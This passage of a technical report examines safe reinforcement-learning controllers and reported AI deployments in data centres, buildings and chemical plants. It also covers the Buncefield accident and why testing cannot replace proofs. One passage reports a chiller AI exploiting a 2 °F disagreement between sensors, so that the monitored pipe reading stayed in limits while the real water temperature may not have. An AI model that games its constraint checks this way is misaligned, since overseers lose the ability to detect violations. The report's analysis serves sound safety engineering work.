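These results show that a filter does not always reduce performance, but the tasks favoured filtering. The drone performed best when it hovered at its target, well inside the safe set, so safety and performance largely required the same behaviour. A chemical plant, by contrast, is often most profitable close to a limit. In the simulated reactor that Bo and colleagues studied, controllers trained to stay in the invariant set settled far from the most profitable operating point.

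Energy management is closer to plant control than drone control is. Krasowski and colleagues summarise a study by Ceusters and colleagues in which controllers with failsafe or random replacement both outperformed an unfiltered one at the start of training. The failsafe version did better than the random one.

### Reducing the number of interventions

Even when a robot's controller performs well on average, a safety intervention that brakes the robot suddenly may strain its hardware and delay its work. In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) tried to prevent such stops while keeping the filter that guarantees safety.

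Their filter approves a short movement only if the robot could still stop safely afterwards. They added an earlier check on the controller's whole next action, which covers several short movements. If that action might lead to an emergency stop, the system looks for a better one by trying random alternatives or aiming for a nearby safe position. The original filter stays in place, so a poor choice at this stage can cause a stop but not a collision.

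In a simulated task, a robot arm had to reach a target near a moving person. With the filter alone, the arm made an emergency stop in 2.5% of steps. Either form of the earlier check reduced this to about 0.25%. Performance did not fall when the check used random alternatives, and fell only slightly when it used nearby positions. All the controllers compared had the filter, so the experiment measured how reducing interventions affected performance, but not how the filter itself affected it.

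Random alternatives worked less well in the OpenAI Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks, because the search often failed to find a safe action. Aiming for a nearby safe position prevented most interventions but slightly reduced performance. Thumm and colleagues also gave the filter the exact position of every obstacle, information that few real tasks would provide. They did so because allowing for obstacles hidden from the sensors would have made the filter more restrictive.

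They also tested a fixed penalty for each intervention, which had worked well in the benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues. On one navigation task, a penalty of 0.01 did not change how often the filter intervened. A penalty of 0.1 made the controller put avoiding interventions above everything else, and its performance collapsed. The two studies come from the same research group and differ mainly in their tasks, so a penalty that works on one process may need retuning on another. Krasowski and colleagues give a similar warning about their own result.

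The cost of interventions to a plant depends on how often they happen and how long each lasts. Suppose an AI adjusts the example reactor once a minute and its filter intervenes as often as the robot's did, 36 times a day. If each intervention lowers the setpoint from 191.5 °C to 187 °C for 15 minutes, the owner loses about €168 an hour on average, more than the €100 an hour the margin costs. Cutting interventions to a tenth would reduce the loss to about €17 an hour.

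### Learning within a limit

In experiments by Krasowski and colleagues, the filtered controllers learned as fast as the unfiltered ones or faster, and performed better at the start. They had fewer actions to try, and none of their trials ended in a violation. The researchers note that an unfiltered controller may sometimes learn more about a process because it also sees what happens after unsafe actions.

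Schiffer and Janson (2025), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, give a mathematical answer for a very simple process. It has one state x, such as the difference between a room's temperature and its target, which changes according to

xₜ₊₁ = axₜ + buₜ + wₜ.

Here u is the heating or cooling, w is random noise, and a and b are unknown at the start. Each step adds a penalty of qx² + ru², so the controller should keep the temperature near its target without using much energy. The expected next state, ax + bu, must always lie between two limits.

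Schiffer and Janson measure the performance lost to learning as regret, the extra cost over T steps compared with a reference controller that is given a and b. The reference controller normally sets u = −Kx, with the best constant K. If that action would take the expected state past a limit, it uses the action that puts the expected state exactly on the limit. Because the reference controller is subject to the same limits as the learning controller, regret excludes the performance lost to the limits themselves.

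For the process studied, a controller can provably stay safe and keep its regret over T steps growing no faster than √T, apart from logarithmic factors. Both guarantees hold with high probability. Earlier methods guaranteed only T^(2/3), measured against a weaker reference controller. Running four times as long roughly doubles the new bound on total regret, which halves the average per step, while the old bound rises about 2.5 times. Even without safety limits, no method can in general do better than √T, so safety doesn't worsen the long-run rate for this process.

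One might expect limits to make learning harder, but active limits can speed it up. If the controller always sets u = −Kx, the process follows

xₜ₊₁ = (a − bK)xₜ + wₜ,

and the data reveal only the combination a − bK. With K = 0.8, for example, a room with a = 0.9 and b = 0.5 behaves exactly like one with a = 0.7 and b = 0.25, because the combination is 0.5 in both. When a limit changes the action, u is no longer the same multiple of x, and the controller can tell the two rooms apart. It gets this information in normal operation, without a deliberate experiment.

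The proof treats two cases. In the first, the noise is large enough to push the process against its limits regularly, and the error in the estimates of a and b shrinks in proportion to 1/√t after t steps. The performance lost at each step is proportional to that error, so the total loss over T steps is proportional to the sum of 1/√t, which is about 2√T.

When the noise is small, the limits rarely matter, so the controller has to learn from deliberate experiments. It uses √T steps for these, which reduces the error to about T^(−1/4). In this case the performance lost at each step is proportional to the square of the error, or 1/√T, so the total loss over T steps again grows as √T. The controller also has to correct some actions near a limit, but these corrections are too rare and small to change that rate.

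To stay safe while it learns, the controller allows only actions that are safe for every pair of a and b still consistent with the data. It must start with a known range for a and b, the distribution of the noise, and an initial controller that leaves some room for experiments. Schiffer and Janson limit the expected state because no controller can keep the actual state within fixed limits when the noise is unbounded. When the noise is bounded, their condition is equivalent to limits on the actual state. The theorem covers a linear process with one state, and √T describes only how regret grows, so the result can't be used to estimate how many euros a reactor would lose while learning.

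A controller can also learn some useful facts without approaching a limit. Suppose a new controller has reduced the example reactor's standard deviation to 1 °C, but its engineers keep the setpoint at 191.5 °C until they have evidence of the improvement. If 200 hourly peaks have a standard deviation of 1 °C, the engineers can be 95% confident that the true standard deviation is below about 1.09 °C, provided the peaks are independent and normally distributed. That would justify a setpoint of about 195.3 °C. Waiting just over eight days for this data costs about €85,000 once, which the hotter setpoint earns back in about nine days.

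### ARIA's economic threshold

Dalrymple has remarked that safety matters only if a system is an acceptable substitute for less safe ones, which limits how much performance a guaranteed system can give up. Writing about advanced AI as a whole in his original thesis for ARIA, he claimed that cooperation on guaranteed AI could be rational if such systems delivered more than 5% of unconstrained AI's potential value during the period of restriction, and if that period lasted less than 15 years.

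The claim comes from a game between two players, who could be companies or countries. Each chooses either to use advanced AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees or to develop mainstream AI without them. The main assumptions are:

- Guarantees make a catastrophic accident less likely, and an accident is equally bad for both players.
- Guaranteed AI earns only a fraction α₀ of mainstream AI's returns for T years, after which the restriction ends.
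- A player who chooses guarantees while the other does not has very little chance of winning the race.
- Losing to a player with guaranteed AI costs almost nothing, because the loser keeps at least 99% of the winner's value.
- Future returns lose value at 5.33% a year, the American federal funds rate when Dalrymple wrote the thesis.

If mainstream AI's returns are the same every year, the share of their total value that guaranteed AI keeps is

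α = α₀(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ,

where γ = 1/1.0533. The first term is the value earned during the restriction and the second is the value earned afterwards. For ten years at 16.9%, one of the thesis's own cases, the formula gives its figure of 66%.

The length of the restriction affects total value much more than the returns during it. Dalrymple describes the current perception of guaranteed AI as 30 years at 3% of mainstream returns, which keeps 23% of the total value. He hoped a successful programme would change that perception to 13 years at 6%, which keeps 54%. Doubling the returns without shortening the restriction would raise the share only to 26%. The 5% threshold is so low because the model assumes full returns will soon follow.

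Passing the threshold would not ensure cooperation either. The thesis classifies the resulting game as a stag hunt, in which both players do best if they both choose guarantees, but a player who expects the other to defect should defect too. In Dalrymple's sensitivity analysis, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma if mainstream AI is unlikely enough to cause an accident. Each player then gains by defecting, whatever the other does.

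A plant owner has less reason to accept a low return, because no later period of unrestricted profit will make up for it. For the example reactor, 5% of what the unconstrained AI adds is about €12 an hour, or €107,000 a year, which might not cover the cost of building and maintaining the system. The guaranteed controller at 191.5 °C keeps 59% of what the unconstrained AI adds, or €145 an hour, and the owner would compare that with what the existing controller already earns.

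## What AI control has delivered in working plants

The guaranteed controller on the example reactor adds €145 an hour on paper. In working plants, closed-loop AI has run cooling systems, several refinery and chemical units and part of a gas plant. Most published results show savings of roughly 10% to 40% in energy or steam. The companies that built or bought the systems made nearly all of these measurements, and few trials compared the AI with another controller under similar conditions.

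### Google's data centres

Google began in 2016 with an AI that recommended cooling settings, and data-centre staff decided whether to apply them. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reported that this saved around 40% of the energy used for cooling. Critics later objected that the claim lacked peer review and that nobody could reproduce it, according to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026).

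*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that operators learned some useful practices from this system's recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load across more equipment. Their main objection was that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, so they asked whether Google could get similar savings without manual steps. Google then let the AI apply its own settings in several data centres.

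Every five minutes, the AI takes readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how different actions would affect energy use and temperatures. The AI discards actions that would break the operators' safety constraints and those it has little confidence in. It sends the best remaining action to the data centre, where a local control system checks it against a separate set of limits. Operators can switch back to conventional rules at any time, and the system leaves AI control automatically if the AI breaks a safety constraint.

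Google also confined the AI to a narrower operating range than it might have used, accepting smaller energy savings. It planned to widen the range as the technology matured. Gamble and Gao don't estimate how much more energy a wider range would have saved.

Energy use per unit of cooling was reportedly 12% below its historical level when autonomous control began, and about 30% below it nine months later. Additional training data is the reported cause, but the seasons may explain part of the improvement. The figures are a trailing twelve-month average, and the AI had been in direct control for less than a year, so the mix of warm and cold months in the average probably changed over time.

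Suppose a cooling system historically used 0.50 kW per ton of cooling over a full year, but only 0.42 kW in a period with more cold months. With an AI that always saves 12%, the system would use 0.44 kW in an average period and 0.37 kW in the colder one. Compared with the yearly figure, the saving would appear to grow from 12% to 26% even though the AI had not improved. Gamble and Gao don't mention any adjustment for weather.

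More recently, Zhan and colleagues (2025) reported energy savings of 14% to 21% at another operating data centre, according to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*. Their controller learned from existing operating records.

### Alternating days in two commercial buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a better-controlled test by researchers from Google, its AI laboratory DeepMind and the cooling company Trane. Their AI controlled the plants that chill water for a university campus and for a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Every five minutes it chose 12 settings, including water temperatures, flow rates and the number of pumps to run.

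The AI had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on later sensor readings. It could guarantee the first kind, because software can check a setpoint before sending it. The second kind depended on predictions from ten neural networks trained on the same data from different starting points. If μ is the networks' average prediction for a reading, σ the spread of their predictions and u the upper limit, the AI could consider an action only if

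μ + σ ≤ u.

This margin is much smaller than a hazardous process would need. If prediction errors were normally distributed with standard deviation σ, an action that only just satisfied this rule would break the limit about 16% of the time. The example reactor needs a margin of 4.27 standard deviations to keep the chance of a trip to 1 in 100,000. The smaller margin was reasonable in these buildings because the customers could accept readings that were occasionally slightly outside their limits.

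Luo and colleagues considered assigning penalties to those violations instead, but found it very hard to get penalty values from the people who ran the buildings. Listing the constraints was also difficult. Facility managers could easily recognise an unacceptable situation, but they had never had to write down every one in advance. Some constraints conflicted, which occasionally left the AI with no permitted action. At other times, the constraints stopped the AI from taking an action that it would have chosen and that the old controller did take. The team relaxed some constraints with Trane's help. This is direct evidence that badly chosen limits reduce performance in a working plant, although the team didn't measure by how much.

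The AI saved some energy by using a disagreement between two temperature sensors, in a way that would worry a safety engineer. The chilled water could be no warmer than 45 °F, measured in the main supply pipe. A sensor inside a chiller read 2 °F higher than the one in the pipe, so the AI set the chiller to 47 °F and the pipe sensor showed 45 °F. The water was within the limit if the chiller's sensor was wrong, but at 47 °F if the pipe sensor was wrong. No check against the pipe sensor could have detected that violation.

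Trane's operators had to flip a switch to give the AI control. The old rule-based controller took over if the AI broke a constraint by more than the tolerated amount or failed to produce an action, and an operator then had to switch the AI back on. Both Trane and the AI team could also end AI control manually.

Each trial lasted three months, and the AI and the old controller ran the plant on alternate days. The researchers discarded the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. Under AI control, the plant used 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less in the mixed-use building. The engineers had tuned the old controllers before the trials, so the savings over a typical building's controls might be larger.

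Alternating days makes it unlikely that weather or a change in occupancy caused the whole difference. But the trials took place between the hot and cold seasons, and the AI saved less when the weather was hot and the load was high, so a full year in a hot climate might bring smaller savings. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) accepts the trials as evidence for reinforcement learning in commercial cooling, but describes them as two live experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout.

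The AI also retrained every day on the latest data and tried promising but uncertain actions 5% of the time. It needed these trials because the old controller had kept many settings constant, so the networks could not learn the effects of changing them. ISO/IEC's guidance on AI and functional safety would rule out such continued learning in a hazardous plant if it could affect how often the safety system had to act.

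### A distillation column at Yokkaichi

The longest-documented case of AI control in a chemical plant is a distillation column at Yokkaichi, Japan, that purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. ENEOS Materials, formerly part of JSR, owns the column, and the automation company Yokogawa supplied the AI controller. Conventional controls could not keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat from elsewhere as possible, so operators adjusted two valves by hand.

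Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes how the companies introduced the AI in three steps. The AI first learned on a simulator. Operators then entered its proposed valve positions themselves, which let them judge the AI before it had control. Finally, the AI moved the valves directly. Yokogawa (2022) announced that the AI had run the column for 35 consecutive days in January and February 2022.

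Some of the AI's limits were built into the control model, which works within 5% of the target liquid level. Plant staff said they could also stop the AI and return to the ordinary control system, and that they had safety instrumentation if something went wrong. During the 35 days, operators phoned a manager several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of.

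These calls point to a problem with measuring success by uninterrupted running. The companies required at least 30 days entirely under AI control, according to Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*. An operator who stopped the AI could have spoiled the trial, which may be why some asked first. A safer trial would count a cautious stop as a normal result, so operators would have no reason to hesitate.

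The AI resumed control of the column after a maintenance shutdown. ENEOS Materials officially adopted it in March 2023 and now uses it routinely. Yokogawa (2023) says that the AI ran stably in summer and winter, with no problems observed, and used 40% less steam than manual control.

The 40% reduction applies only to the steam that operators had used to maintain the liquid level. If that was a quarter of all the steam the column used, total steam use fell by 10%. The comparison is also with manual operation, so it doesn't show how the AI would perform against a newly designed conventional controller. But earlier attempts to automate the valves with conventional methods had failed, which suggests that the AI solved a hard control problem.

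Yokogawa's two accounts differ on how well the AI worked after changes to the plant. In its 2023 announcement, Yokogawa said the same AI model could remain in use after the plant was modified during a routine shutdown. In the later account, it said a new, more stable version started in April 2022, after the shutdown that followed the first trial. Both could be true if they refer to different changes, but together they are weak evidence that an AI can keep working in a modified plant without retraining.

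### Refinery units at Kawasaki and gas treatment at Fadhili

The Japanese refiner ENEOS and the AI company Preferred Networks have automated larger units at ENEOS's Kawasaki refinery. According to ENEOS (2023, 2024), their AI has run a butadiene extraction unit continuously since January 2023 and a crude oil distillation unit since January 2024. *Eneos and PFN commences world's first AI-based autonomous operation* (Indian Chemical News, 2024) reports that the AI monitors 24 key factors and adjusts 13 valves at the same time on the crude unit. ENEOS says in *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that both units are more economical, stable and efficient than under manual operation. As at Yokkaichi, the company itself made this comparison with human operators.

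Yokogawa has since applied its algorithm at Fadhili, a gas plant in Saudi Arabia owned by the state oil company Aramco. The project was announced on 29 October 2025 (Control Global, *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents*). Several coordinated AI controllers run the unit that removes acid gases such as hydrogen sulphide from natural gas. A liquid called amine absorbs the acid gases, and steam then heats the amine to drive them out so the plant can reuse it.

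The engineers trained the controllers on a simulator and tested them against a range of disturbances. They then introduced AI control to the unit's sections in stages until it covered the core process. Engineer Live's *AI agency* says the plant's existing safety and interlock functions remained fully intact. An interlock automatically prevents a dangerous action or shuts equipment down. The article also says the algorithm needs no predefined model, although the simulator that trained the controllers is such a model.

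Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* reports that the first results were a 10% to 15% reduction in amine and steam use and about 5% in power use. These are preliminary figures from the companies, which were still evaluating the results in detail. The amine and steam savings are probably linked, since a plant that circulates less amine needs less steam to heat it.

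Hydrocarbon Engineering gives no figure for the acid gas left in the product. Using less amine can leave more hydrogen sulphide in the gas, just as using less steam can leave more impurities in Evonik's butene. Because hydrogen sulphide is toxic and corrosive, a smaller quality margin at Fadhili could also reduce the safety margin. A full evaluation would need to show how close the treated gas came to its limit before and after the change.

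### Worse results outside the simulator

A trial at a research factory in Darmstadt, Germany, shows how much of a gain seen in simulation can be lost in a real plant. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) analyses an AI that ran a heating network with two gas-fired generators, a boiler and a heat store. The AI trained in simulation, and then every three minutes it chose which equipment to run.

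The developers required the AI to run each generator for at least three hours at a time and to choose only between preset temperatures. If the temperature in a buffer tank left a fixed range, the old rule-based controller took over until the temperature was back in range. The preset temperatures made operation more stable but ruled out some possible savings.

| Measure | Rules, simulated | AI, simulated | Rules, real | AI, real |
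|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall in supply temperature (°C) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |
| CO₂ emissions (g per kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |

In 90 simulated days, the AI cut operating costs by 18%. In three real days, it raised them by almost 4% and missed the target temperature by about three times as much as the old rules did. Only emissions improved, and not by much. In both simulation and the real factory, the AI kept switching the heat store between charging and discharging and never used the second generator. This steadied the system but didn't take advantage of changes in electricity prices.

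Over two days, the simulator's totals for electricity and gas came within 6% and 5% of the measurements. This accuracy evidently did not ensure that the simulated plant responded to the AI's actions as the real one did.

The trial lasted only three days and the two controllers started from different conditions, so the small increase in cost could be due to chance. The larger temperature shortfall is harder to attribute to chance. The trial is especially useful because it tested the same AI in simulation and in a real plant, and its developers published an unfavourable result.

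### How these deployments secured safety

Most of these owners chose to put safeguards around the AI rather than prove it safe. Google, Luo and colleagues, Yokogawa and the Darmstadt team all describe limits, fallbacks or existing safety equipment, but none presents a proof that the process will stay within its limits. Google and Trane could prevent the AI from sending a forbidden setpoint, but this does not guarantee the resulting temperature.

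The deployments also use ideas from the other positions. The Darmstadt AI's objective included penalties for temperature errors and equipment starts, as people who favour incentives recommend. Yokogawa's partner at the Nara Institute of Science and Technology credits the reliability of Yokogawa's system partly to process knowledge built into the reward. Operators at Google, Trane's sites and Yokkaichi could take back control but did not approve each action.

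Some evidence suggests that correcting a controller's unsafe actions works better than relying on penalties. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, describes a cooling controller that started by imitating an existing one. A separate step then corrected its unsafe actions. This controller broke temperature limits far less often than one that relied on penalties, and it still saved substantial power.

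| Site | What the AI controls | Time under AI control | Compared with | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centres | Cooling settings | Nine months in the 2018 report | Historical performance | 12%, rising to about 30%, less energy per unit of cooling |
| University campus | Chilled-water plant | Alternate days for three months | Rule-based controller | 9% less energy |
| Mixed-use building | Chilled-water plant | Alternate days for three months | Rule-based controller | 13% less energy |
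| Yokkaichi | Two valves on a distillation column | 35 days, then regular use from 2022 | Manual control | 40% less steam for level control |
| Kawasaki | Butadiene and crude oil units | Since January 2023 and January 2024 | Manual control | More economical and efficient |
| Fadhili | Acid gas removal | Announced in October 2025 | Not stated | 10–15% less amine and steam, about 5% less power |
| Darmstadt | Heating network | Three days | Rule-based controller | Almost 4% higher cost, larger temperature shortfall |

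The developers or owners measured every result in the table, so none of the results is independent. The percentages also can't be used to rank the AI systems, because each measures a different quantity against a different baseline. A 9% saving over a tuned controller may be a greater achievement than a 40% saving over operators adjusting two valves by hand.

None of these owners reports running the same AI with and without its safeguards. The results therefore show that AI with safeguards can save energy, but not how much the safeguards reduced performance. Google's narrower operating range and the constraints that Trane relaxed suggest that they reduced it at least somewhat.

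### What a fair comparison needs

Savings measured without a control group, like Evonik's, may have causes other than the AI. An AI project often brings new sensors and repaired valves, which can save energy by themselves. Luo and colleagues improved the old controller's settings while preparing the buildings for AI. If they had compared the AI's performance with the plant's earlier records, they would have credited the AI with those improvements too.

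Alternating controllers also makes it easier to judge whether a saving is due to chance. Suppose that weather-adjusted daily energy use has a standard deviation of 10%, and that each day is independent. With 45 days for each controller, the difference between them has a standard error of about 2%, so a 9% saving is very unlikely to be chance. With three days each, the standard error is about 8%, and even a real saving of 9% would be hard to detect.

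Many industrial plants could test two controllers by alternating between them, though they would give up some savings during the trial. Processes that take weeks to settle, or that wear out a catalyst, are harder to test this way because one controller's effects carry over into the other's turn.

A trial with a good control group can still give the wrong result if it measures too small a part of the plant. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026) examined this problem in heating and cooling in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*. Of 80 papers on field trials in commercial buildings, only 34 controlled a whole building. None of the other 46 explicitly accounted for heat flowing in from neighbouring rooms.

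Khabbazi and Kircher illustrate the error with a simulated building in which an advanced controller heats one quarter of the floor area. The controller lets that quarter cool slightly, which cuts the quarter's heating bill from $10.17 to $8.34 over five days, an apparent saving of 18%. But the cooler rooms draw heat from the rest of the building, where the bill rises by $1.21. The whole building saves only $0.62, or about 1.5%.

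Industrial units also exchange heat. The AI at Yokkaichi saves steam partly by using more waste heat. This saving is real if the heat would otherwise have gone into cooling water, but if another unit would have used it, that unit may now need more steam. Luo and colleagues measured the whole chilled-water plant, which avoids most of the problem, but warmer water could still make fans elsewhere in a building use more power. The safest measure is the energy entering the whole site, although a small saving may be hard to detect in such a large total.

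### Long runs without reported accidents

A long run under AI control shows that the AI can handle the ordinary variation that occurred during the run. Outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C in the first year at Yokkaichi, which is useful evidence that the AI can handle changes in weather. The run doesn't show how the AI would respond to events that didn't occur, such as a pump failure or a leak.

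The absence of reported accidents is weaker evidence of safety, because companies choose which trials to announce and rarely have to disclose a trip or a decision to switch an AI off. Serious accidents are also too rare to show which controller is safer. In the example reactor, the chance of a year without a hazardous event is 98% under the profit-maximising AI and 99.9% under the cautious one.

Trip counts would be much more informative. The profit-maximising reactor has about an 85% chance of at least one trip in a year, compared with about 9% for the cautious one. An owner could publish the number of trips and alarms before and after introducing AI, how close the process came to its limits in each period, and how often control went back to the old controller. Luo and colleagues did some of this for one of their trials, reporting how often each controller broke each constraint. The AI satisfied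 most constraints about as often as the old rules did.

The records should also give the cause of each handover, because the learning algorithm is only one possible source of failure. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes an earlier test in a commercial building where controllers often failed because of communication errors between computers. A fallback has to take over when the AI sends no command, as well as when it sends a dangerous one.

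## Whether the assumptions behind a guarantee hold

A proof that a controller is safe applies to a model of the plant. The barrier function for the 10 m tank shows that the tank can't overflow if the inlet delivers the flow the filter allows and the gauge is accurate. An auditor can check the algebra without visiting the plant, but someone has to inspect the inlet and the gauge. Trip-rate calculations and penalties also depend on a model, usually a less detailed one.

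### Fouling, ageing and new feedstock

Plants change after engineers have modelled them. According to *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes*, a plant's historical data may not describe how it runs now because of fouling, ageing, design changes and new operating regimes. Collecting new data often means stopping production, which makers of bulk chemicals may be unable to afford, so an outdated model can stay in use for a long time.

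The reactor with a balance point of 192 °C can recover from any temperature up to 196.3 °C, provided full cooling lowers its temperature by 0.3 °C a minute. If deposits in the cooling jacket weaken full cooling by a fifth, the highest recoverable temperature falls to 195.5 °C. A safety filter that still used the old limit would treat 196 °C as safe. From there the temperature would keep rising even at full cooling and would pass 200 °C after about 31 minutes.

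New feedstock can have the same effect even when the equipment is clean. If a more reactive feed makes the deviation double every eight minutes instead of ten, the highest recoverable temperature again falls to 195.5 °C. If the jacket is also dirty, the limit falls to 194.8 °C. Engineers can plan for the dirtiest jacket and the most reactive feed they expect, but they then lose about 1.5 °C of usable range on ordinary days.

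A calculated probability can also be wrong because of rare conditions that are hard to see in the data. At 191.5 °C, the example reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a trip each hour if its hourly peaks always have a standard deviation of 2 °C. If an occasional bad batch of feed raises the standard deviation to 4 °C in one hour out of 1,000, the average chance rises to about 1 in 36,000. There would be only about nine such hours a year, so the temperature records would look almost the same.

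### Valves that stick

A filter can control the flow into a tank only if the valve follows its commands. Suppose the level is rising by 2 m/h and the inlet valve sticks just as the level reaches 6 m, where the filter first intervenes. The filter sends lower and lower commands, but the tank still overflows two hours later.

If designers add a stuck valve or a leaking inlet to the model, the proof fails until the tank has a drain or a second shut-off valve.

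### A stuck gauge at Buncefield

A faulty sensor can give wrong readings to a controller and its monitor at the same time. The Competent Authority, a group of British regulators, describes such a fault in *Buncefield* (2011), its account of an explosion at an oil depot in Hertfordshire.

On the night of 10 December 2005, Tank 912 at Buncefield was filling with petrol from a pipeline. At 3:05 a.m. the reading from its level gauge stopped changing, although the tank was still filling. The gauge's three high-level alarms all depended on that reading, so none sounded. A separate high-level switch should then have closed the pipeline valves, but it was inoperable. By 5:37 a.m. petrol was spilling from the roof. More than 250,000 litres escaped, and the vapour spread into a cloud about 360 metres across. It exploded just after 6 a.m., starting a fire that lasted five days. More than 40 people were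 injured, but nobody died. According to HSE's *Buncefield response*, five companies were convicted after the investigation and had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs.

The high-level switch had a test lever that needed a padlock to hold it in its working position. The manufacturer didn't explain this to the installer, whose staff apparently thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering and left it off. After each periodic test, the lever could then drop into a position that disabled the switch, so testing could introduce a hidden fault.

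The gauge and the switch were separate devices, but they were under the same management, and the same firm installed the switch and maintained the gauge. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, and nobody had found out why. The Competent Authority points out that, with the gauge unreliable and the switch disabled, each fault made the depot more dependent on the other device. An analyst who had assumed that the switch would fail on one demand in 100 would have underestimated its probability of failure that night by a factor of 100, because a disabled switch was certain to fail.

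Comparing the gauge's reading with the incoming flow could have exposed the fault. If the pipeline delivered 550 cubic metres an hour throughout, the tank took in about 1,400 cubic metres, nearly a quarter of its capacity, between the gauge sticking and the overflow. The reading didn't change in that time. Later versions of the gauging system could raise an alarm when the level and the filling data disagreed. But the supervisors had no direct reading of the flow in that pipeline, so the depot would have needed another source of data as well as better software.

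The depot didn't use AI, but a stuck gauge would threaten an AI-controlled tank under any of the four approaches to safety:

- A penalty for a high level would have had no effect, because the measured level never became high.
- If the 10 m tank's gauge stuck at 8 m, its barrier function would go on allowing a rise of 1 m/h. The tank could overflow two hours later without any error in the proof.
- An independent guard is the best protection against a stuck gauge. Buncefield had one, and poor maintenance defeated it.
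- Operators would have been exposed because the supervisors controlled filling by waiting for the alarms, which depended on the gauge.

Tanker drivers and members of the public eventually saw the vapour and alerted the staff, who pressed the fire alarm. The alarm started a firewater pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud.

### Hazards nobody specified

The Competent Authority also found that the explosion was far more severe than anyone could reasonably have expected from what was known in 2005. A specification written before the accident could have included an overflow, but it would have understated the harm. It might then have allowed too high a probability of overflow, or set too low a penalty for one.

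Some of the depot's written assumptions were false. The operator stated in its safety report that the spill-containment walls around the tanks complied with industry codes. The codes required watertight, fire-resistant joints, but the joints in these walls were neither, and staff had seen some of them leak. During the fire, fuel and firewater escaped and reached drains that the site operators had never identified. A valid proof based on the safety report could have reached the false conclusion that spills would stay on the site.

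Simple guards have an advantage when the cause of a hazard was not listed in advance. A pressure-relief valve opens at high pressure regardless of the cause, whereas a proof that the pressure stays safe needs a model of everything that can raise it. The valve still has to be large enough for the worst case, and the relief system at T2 Laboratories was too small for the second reaction.

### Attacks on safety systems

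The probability that a safety system fails on demand normally describes accidental faults. An intruder can disable the shutdown system before raising the temperature, so multiplying the control system's failure rate by that probability no longer gives the accident rate. In 2017, attackers used the Triton malware against the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East.

A guarantee that assumes an independent safety system therefore depends on the owner keeping that system independent. Keeping the safety controllers off other networks and allowing changes only from the cabinet both help. At Buncefield, all control-room staff could change any setting in the gauging system, including the alarm levels, although there is no sign that this contributed to the accident.

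### Why testing cannot replace a proof

An owner who distrusts models might prefer to run the controller and count its failures. Winther and Fredriksen cite two 1993 papers against this approach, including *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli.

Suppose a controller handles K inputs an hour and fails on each with probability p. The chance that it runs for t hours without a failure is

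(1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ e^(−λt),

where λ = Kp is the failure rate per hour. To support a rate below 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence, the test must be long enough that a controller with exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of passing. Setting e^(−λt) to 0.05 gives

t = ln 20 / λ ≈ 3.0 / 0.00001 ≈ 300,000 hours,

or about 34 years. A single failure during the test raises the requirement to about 474,000 hours, or 54 years.

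Even a controller that fails half as often as the limit allows has only a 22% chance of passing this test by running for 34 years without a failure. For a 90% chance of passing, its true failure rate would have to be about 28 times lower than the limit. The calculation assumes that neither the plant nor the controller changes, so strictly, the test would have to restart whenever the AI was retrained.

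This target is easy by aviation standards. Butler and Finelli classify failure rates between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 million per hour as "moderate reliability". For a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in ten hours, they calculate an expected test time of more than a million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. The reactor's target is more feasible to test, because 100 identical reactors could complete the 300,000 hours in about four months, but none of them would have more than four months of fouling and wear by the end.

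Butler and Finelli tried extrapolating from the improvement developers see as they fix faults. They used data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's chance of failing on an input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target once programmers had removed 23 bugs, but finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years of testing.

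Simulation helps much more when a controller acts slowly. An AI that chooses a setpoint once a minute makes 18 million decisions in 300,000 hours. If a computer can simulate and check each decision in a tenth of a second, the test takes about three weeks. Butler and Finelli accept that accelerated testing can work for very slow systems, though they warn that checking each answer may take longer than producing it. Engineers could learn a great deal from a successful test about the AI's decisions in the simulated plant, but the test would provide no evidence that the simulator includes fouling, sticking valves and disabled switches at realistic rates.

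Earlier evidence can also shorten the test. Suppose that, from the design and from experience with similar controllers, engineers are 80% confident that the failure rate is below the limit. If their uncertainty about the rate follows an exponential distribution, their confidence is equivalent to about 161,000 hours of testing without a failure, and the required test shrinks from 34 years to 16. A regulator who doesn't share their confidence has no reason to accept the shorter test.

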